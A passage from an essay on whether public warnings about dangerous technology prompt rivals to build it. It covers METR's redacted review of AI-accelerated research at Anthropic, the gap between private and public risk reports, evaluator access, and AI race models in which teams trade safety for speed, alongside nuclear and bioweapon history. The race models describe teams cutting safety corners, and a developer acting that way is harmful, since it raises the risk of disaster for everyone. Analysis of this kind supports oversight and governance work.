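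Publishing hashes, as Anthropic did for software flaws, would not solve this. A hash becomes proof only when the company publishes the description it was made from. A flaw is usually safe to describe once users have installed the patch, but a research method may remain valuable to competitors until they find it or something better.

Even with the details removed, the warning signaled feasibility. Other developers could still learn that a leading company had roughly doubled its pace, that AI probably accounted for most of the change, and that the company thought its methods worth hiding. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A company can redact unimportant material to make it seem important, but METR had read the redacted pages and vouched for their importance. METR's independence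 made the warning more credible to the public and, unavoidably, to Anthropic's competitors.

How much this influenced a competitor depends on what it already believed. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", so it would have learned little from METR's conclusion that the idea worked. The redacted details would probably have helped it more. A smaller developer, or a government that had doubted whether AI could do research, would have learned more from the conclusion. Both might also have felt the fear effect, because a competitor whose pace has doubled is harder to catch.

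The redactions therefore seem well chosen if the purpose was to avoid helping the companies closest to Anthropic. But they would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so what was removed is weak evidence about the motive.

### The August risk report

The public also depends on what a company chooses to say when no outsider can check it against the company's private records. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. It therefore mattered whether the speed-up was slightly below or slightly above a factor of two.

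In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

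The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it omitted how close that guess was to the threshold, and it is hard to see how a competitor could have used that detail. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

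Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Even a heavily redacted report let an informed reader reach a strong conclusion. Investors might also welcome such news, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

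### Commercial secrecy and access to the evidence

Critics of the AI companies doubt that the companies' conduct matches their warnings. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required.

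Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced in September that he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Both statements are hard to read as marketing, because Coxon gave up his job and few customers want to hear that a supplier has no plan for controlling its future products. Their remarks are good evidence that the fear inside the companies is sincere, but they do not settle whether any particular redaction is necessary, because a company can fear its technology and still want to keep its lead.

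The dispute over the METR report reached the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in her reply of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

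Byrne (2026) responded the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the report but saw none against showing it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. He thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

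Byrne's distinction is a good one. A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so giving it the report would accelerate other developers only if someone leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, since a committee has many members and staff, and a single page could help a competitor. But that is a reason to protect the document, perhaps by letting a few people read it in a secure room, rather than withhold it. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, proposed that Congress subpoena the full version.

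Anthropic's own answer is to rely on outside evaluators. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoning and conclusions. It says they should have the necessary expertise and hold no shares in the company. Evaluators with this access can also check the company's redactions. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk that one of Anthropic's models would commit sabotage, and judged the redactions against four criteria. In November, METR was able to reveal the difference in wording because it had access to the private August report.

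Anthropic still has a good deal of control under this arrangement. It chose to let METR in and decided what METR could publish, and it has not given other evaluators the same access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. An evaluator with a legal right of access would not depend on the company's goodwill, so readers could more easily trust it when it said nothing about a redacted page.

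Giving the evidence to governments is also risky, because officials may draw a different conclusion from it than the company intends. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying China would not join one. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI," he said, "then nothing else matters." An official who thinks this way might respond to confidential proof that AI can accelerate AI research by regulating the companies or by helping them go faster.

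## When a warning leads to building and when it does not

A government or company that learns of a dangerous technology may try to stop it, try to get it first or do nothing. The warnings described so far produced all three responses. The table compares eleven of these warnings.

| Warning and reader | What it revealed, and how precisely | What the reader already believed | Could the reader act? | What the reader did |
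|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris fission note, 1939: German and British officials | A chain reaction was likely; one measured number, no cost or design | Little about uranium; some British advisers doubted a bomb | Yes, on research | Secured uranium, paid for experiments |
| Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939: Roosevelt | A bomb was possible, perhaps too heavy to fly; no cost | Most advisers thought a bomb very unlikely | Yes | Set up a committee, which got $6,000 |
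| Frisch–Peierls memorandum, 1940: British government | About a pound of uranium-235 was enough (far too low) | Uranium was useless in wartime | Yes, on research | Set up a committee, then decided to build |
| MAUD report, 1941: Washington | About 10 kg, with a method, cost and date | No bomb was likely before 1945 | Yes | Expanded research, then built |
| MAUD report, 1941: Moscow | The same | A bomb was 15 to 20 years off; the report might be a trick | Barely, during the invasion | Almost nothing for a year, then a small laboratory |
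| Geneva Protocol, 1925: Ishii | Diplomats could imagine germ warfare; nothing on methods | Unknown | Not without the army | Lobbied for a programme |
| American warnings about bioterrorism, 1990s: al-Qaeda | Germ weapons were simple to make; vague and partly false | It already wanted weapons of mass destruction | Hardly | Spent a few thousand dollars and failed |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024: researchers and funders | Possible in 10 to 30 years, perhaps fatal to everyone; 299 pages | Feasible and exciting | Yes, in time | Several gave up the goal or refused to fund it |
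| Hassabis's remark about AI, 2012: Musk | Machines might dispose of humanity; no date or cost | He worried about other disasters | Yes, with money | Invested in DeepMind, later co-founded OpenAI |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024: American officials | AGI by 2027, with figures for money and power | Some already feared China | Yes | A commission called for a race; Congress did not act |
| Project Glasswing, 2026: rival developers | AI could find serious software flaws; unfixed flaws kept secret | They were building similar models | Yes | Carried on |

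The last column lists what happened after each warning, but the warning did not always cause it. The evidence for Ishii's motive is hearsay, and nobody has shown that the American commission got its idea from Aschenbrenner.

### Patterns and exceptions

Readers of warnings changed course most sharply when they had the means to build a technology but thought it too remote to pursue. Britain in 1940 and the United States in 1941 both had capable physicists and money, but their advisers expected nothing useful from uranium in time for the war. Germany does not fit this pattern, because it had physicists, an army office for the work and an early warning but never tried to build a bomb. Al-Qaeda tried to build a weapon even though it had almost none of the means.

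Al-Qaeda could try because it was cheap to do so, and most of the first responses in the table were cheap too. Spending large sums required much more confidence. Ord compares that choice to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government that spends too little on a bomb loses the money and gets no weapon, and in 1940 nobody knew even roughly how much would be enough. The news that a bomb was feasible was "just a single bit of information", but it removed much of this risk. Ord's evidence is that the Soviet Union expanded its project in 1942 and again after Hiroshima. Britain needed less proof, and Churchill accepted the MAUD plan about fifteen months before Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago produced the first chain reaction.

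A figure that physicists could check helped persuade the British and American governments, but the Soviet government received the same figure and did almost nothing with it for a year. The figure seems to have mattered only where the people in charge listened to people who could check it. Musk and Altman acted without such a figure, but they were risking private money and did not have to convince a treasury.

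Fear of a rival was a motive in most cases where someone built the technology. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's 1947 remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. But fear had little effect on readers of warnings who thought the weapon impractical, such as the American Uranium Committee in 1940.

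The scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria and the founders of OpenAI both believed that their technology might kill everyone. The scientists didn't expect a rival to build the organism if they stopped, and had no reason to think it would be safer in their hands. Musk and Altman thought Google would build AGI whatever they did, and that the result would depend partly on who built it first. People who learn that a technology could kill its makers are therefore most likely to hold back if they expect others to do the same.

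### The warnings nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample, because historians study the warnings that somebody acted on. If Tizard had ignored the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, few people would have heard of it. Hardly anyone remembers the bomb proposals that Soviet officials ignored in 1940, or the chemists who pointed out the danger of mirror organisms in the 1990s.

Useful technical results can go unnoticed in the same way. Ord notes that Soviet scientists published findings on how well graphite and heavy water slow neutrons, and that scientists in the foreign programmes that needed this information apparently did not notice. Soviet physicists also overlooked a 1940 American paper on neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They found it three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium.

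Histories can make warnings seem more likely to lead to building than they are, because historians are more likely to remember the ones that did. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 warnings in 100 lead someone to build, and that historians remember all 5 of these but only 10 of the other 95. Someone who reads the histories will find 15 warnings, 5 of which led to building, and conclude that the rate is one in three when it is actually one in twenty.

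Secrecy causes the opposite error, because a programme that a warning inspired may never be discovered. Al-Zawahiri's message was discovered only by chance. Nobody can say how far the two errors offset each other.

People also tend to leave out the caveats when they retell well-known cases. Lewis and colleagues write that the Geneva Protocol "informed Japan that Western powers thought biological weapons had utility", and that American concern prompted al-Qaeda's programme. These were brief examples in a paper on another subject, and they omit al-Qaeda's earlier interest in such weapons and the doubts about Ishii's motive. The cases are good evidence that a warning can contribute to a decision to build, but a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

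### Learning from a rival's success

Economists have studied a simpler form of the problem, in which firms race to make an invention without knowing how hard it is. In Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991), when a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm learns that it has fallen behind, but also that the project may be easier than it feared. Choi expresses this encouragement as "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models left out this effect. If it is strong enough, the firm that is behind speeds up instead of dropping out.

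Suppose a firm puts the chance that a project is feasible at 0.3, and thinks that a team working on a feasible project has a 0.2 chance of success each year. If the firm sees a rival succeed, its belief in feasibility rises to 1, because nobody can succeed at something impossible. If instead one team works for five years without success, the firm has to allow for the chance that the project is feasible and the team was unlucky. Five failures in a row have a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if the project is feasible, and 1 if it is not. The new belief is

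(0.3 × 0.33) ÷ (0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.12

Suppose a firm thinks a technology has a 0.3 chance of being feasible and that, if it is, the firm has a 0.2 chance of building it within a year. The firm's overall chance of success that year is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If the year's work costs 100 and winning is worth 1,000, its expected return is 60, so it stays out. If a rival then succeeds, the firm learns that the technology is feasible, and its chance rises to 0.2. It should now enter if coming second is worth more than 500, since 0.2 × 500 equals the cost. Coming second may be worth almost nothing for a patent, but it can be worth a great deal for a weapon, as the Soviet Union judged in 1945.

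*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) focuses on what happens when nobody succeeds. Firms grow pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race. With more competitors, each firm tries harder at any given level of belief that the project is feasible, but there are also more failures to learn from. In the example, if two independent teams both failed for five years, the belief would fall to about 0.04.

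Firms can learn from each other's failures only if they see them, and the same is true of governments. Germany secretly gave up on building an atomic bomb in 1942, so its decision did not make anyone in Washington less confident that one could be built. The United States could not have hidden the bombing of Hiroshima. Weapons programmes can usually hide their failures more easily than their final successes, so the news that reaches other countries will tend to make a weapon look more feasible than the full record would.

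A warning is weaker evidence of feasibility than a success, but a warning from someone who is not building the technology encourages readers without discouraging them, since it does not show that they have fallen behind. A developer that warns about its own technology gives its rivals both encouraging and discouraging news. Choi thinks his model may also help explain why firms sometimes shelve inventions, presumably because announcing them would show competitors what is possible.

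### Information in a race that has already begun

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when teams already racing to build a powerful AI learn about one another's abilities. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

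A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
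| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's ability, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout their model. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. If all abilities are public, the leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind. Whether it is safer to publish abilities or keep them private depends on the setting, as the first two rows show.

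Their model leaves no room for luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it, in a model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology. How much a lead is worth depends on what they call decisiveness, m. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

The parameter m measures how decisive a race is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety adds more to a state's chance of winning. Public knowledge of both states' abilities is usually safer than private knowledge, since a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to take risks. But private knowledge is safer when a race is very decisive and the states are bitter rivals. In the main simulation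 of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this happens at m = 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a project, when luck matters a lot, and secrecy is safer near the end. One of their examples is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the Americans that they could not catch up. The US Air Force already believed it was behind, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the race, though Khrushchev would have had to admit he had very few missiles.

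States also have to guess how decisive a race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid progress could lead states to take needless risks. They gave language models as an example, because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. Three years later, language models were speeding up research at the companies that made them, so it was hard to tell hype from a fair warning.

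Both models assume a fixed set of competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work should let states choose not to compete. This is a serious limit because the main worry about a warning is that it will bring in a new competitor. The models can still show how a new competitor would affect the risk. The third row of the table has the same settings as the first but one more team, and the chance of disaster is higher in all three columns. A warning that attracted a third team could therefore do more harm than one that only told two existing teams about each other.

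### Why so few countries have built atomic bombs

Every government has known since August 1945 that atomic bombs work. Wiener expected other countries to need only a few years to build their own. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). About ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

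Many of the other states could have built nuclear weapons but decided not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil as countries with the technical ability. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed not to acquire the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and a state that broke its promise would risk a strong international response. Under the decision rule, these governments had a high p but also a high C, and many had allies or peaceful neighbours that kept L low.

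The US government tested how much of the difficulty lay in the design. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only published information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because analysts worried about which country would be next to get the bomb. The weapon had to be powerful enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. The supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, to avoid giving hints with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

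The physicists could have designed a simple bomb that fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. They chose the harder implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished after about three person-years of work. In their report they named two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos: "knowing that a bomb could be built" and having the technical literature published since 1945. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage helped, because no other team tried the problem with the literature but without knowing that a bomb could be built.

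It is still uncertain how well the bomb would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, notes that the laboratory's reviewers disagreed with the physicists' figures and thought their confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. He suspected that it would have produced a few kilotons at most. But in a document that the National Security Archive posted in 2025, James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, calls the experiment a success. Dobson also remembered Frank telling him that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The new evidence makes a working design more likely than Wellerstein thought, but the pages that could settle the question are still secret.

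A design is also only a small part of what a country needs to build a bomb. The report estimated that to make 50 kilograms of plutonium, a country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year and several hundred people to run them. A review in Inference (2021) of Wellerstein's later book on nuclear secrecy reaches the same conclusion about later programmes. The information has long been available, and the nuclear material is much harder to get.

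### Skill that documents do not carry

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge. They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

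MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how the work of building the atomic bomb at Los Alamos was underestimated. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Early plans for the laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and 5 secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because tasks that had looked simple, such as shaping explosives without cracks or bubbles, turned out to be very hard. Even in the 1980s, designers with the best computers relied on test explosions to correct their calculations, and considered a prediction "pretty good" if it was within 25 per cent.

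Frank made much the same point when he introduced the Nth Country briefings. He thought official blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the work, he suggested they could not, because Livermore had selected these three very strictly.

Written instructions have often helped less than one would expect. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Soviet scientists still had to reinvent many American methods even though Klaus Fuchs had given them plans. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this seems to have made little difference to the speed of Pakistan's program. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests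 failed, partly because they were inexperienced and partly because they were trying new designs and materials.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first. This seems right for states, since the Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan all eventually built nuclear weapons. But a small group with little money may run out of time, as al-Qaeda did.

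The barrier can also shrink. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first only a few gifted technicians could make it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. The same could happen with the rare skills now needed to make mirror bacteria. In AI, the barrier has sometimes been low from the start. Two recent graduates replicated GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it.

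### Ways to warn while revealing less

Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to predict, before starting work, whether it will produce hazardous information. They also advise them to ask how much the information would help good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They consider a fact more hazardous if it is the hardest missing piece of a project, or if it can replace money or skill that an attacker lacks. By that test, the most hazardous part of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum was the finding that a bomb needed only a small amount of uranium-235, because no other missing fact did as much to make the project look practical.

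Frisch and Peierls gave their warning privately, to the British government alone. This kept the idea from Germany but also started a British bomb project. Private warnings can also leak, as the MAUD report did. Ord estimates from the record of Soviet spying that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years.

Private warnings also get less scrutiny. The MAUD Committee corrected the memorandum's estimate of the critical mass because James Chadwick happened to know of a measurement that Frisch and Peierls had missed. A smaller or less expert group might have accepted the figure. The biologists who studied mirror bacteria reduced this problem by asking outside specialists to prove them wrong before they published, but each specialist they consulted increased the risk of a leak.

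**Omitting enabling detail** is useful when readers can judge the danger without it. It worked badly for the new botulinum toxin, because other laboratories could not test the alarming claim until they had the bacterium. Lewis and colleagues think fuller disclosure might have been better in that case, since a terrorist would still have needed considerable skill to turn the sequence into a weapon. They would be more cautious about a result that could help someone make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, because the worst outcome is much worse.

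*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, more recent guidance, addresses people who find a way past the checks on orders for custom DNA. It advises them to take as few steps as possible towards creating a biological hazard. Someone who makes the dangerous material to prove the point may commit a crime, and also shows that the method works. But a company can dismiss an untested weakness as theoretical. The guidance suggests leaving any test to professional threat assessors working under secure conditions, though outsiders would then have to take the results on trust.

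The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could brief the people able to stop the work, who were funders and the few laboratories likely to try it. This is much harder with AI, because the companies that could stop are the ones that want to build, and a government that could restrain them could also decide to race. Frisch and Peierls had a similar problem, since the only people who could defend Britain against a bomb were also the people who could order one. Warning only a small audience also leaves out the public, whose support officials may need before they can impose limits.

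An early warning reaches people before they have spent years on a project, but the evidence is weaker and they may ignore it. By the time the evidence is strong, somebody may already have the dangerous result. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, contagious between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, and scientists declared a moratorium on such work. By then people already knew the result existed, and the dispute drew more attention to it.

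Lewis and colleagues use this case to argue for deciding before an experiment begins. They also describe a dilemma that would have arisen whenever the decision was made. Publishing the mutations might help someone make a pandemic virus, but withholding them would make it harder for health agencies to notice the same mutations in wild birds. Deciding early also has drawbacks, since nobody can foresee every hazardous result and a cautious funder may block useful work.

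### What silence gives away

Withholding information can reveal that it matters. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. After the war, the first release of the official Smyth report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of material that can shut a reactor down. Officials removed that sentence from the next version. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two texts sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

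Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) describes a harder case. In late 1945 nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, began using the Smyth report and pre-war papers to study how it worked. They described implosion, which was still secret, in a book they planned to publish. Officials could either ask them to delete the passage, which would confirm that the guess was right, or say nothing and let a correct description of the Nagasaki bomb into print.

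Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, recommended that the War Department neither approve nor condemn such books. The reasoning about likelihood ratios supports him, because silence is evidence that a guess is right only if officials would have been less likely to stay silent about a wrong one. If they refuse to comment on every outside manuscript, a reader learns nothing from the refusal. But they must then also let dangerous passages pass without comment and leave harmless errors uncorrected.

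General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, would not accept that. He insisted that the section on bomb design be removed. The scientists agreed to drop it if he wrote a letter clearing them of suspicion, but he declined. The manuscript was the first from outside the project that its declassification office had considered, so Bradbury's rule of silence failed the first time anyone could have applied it.
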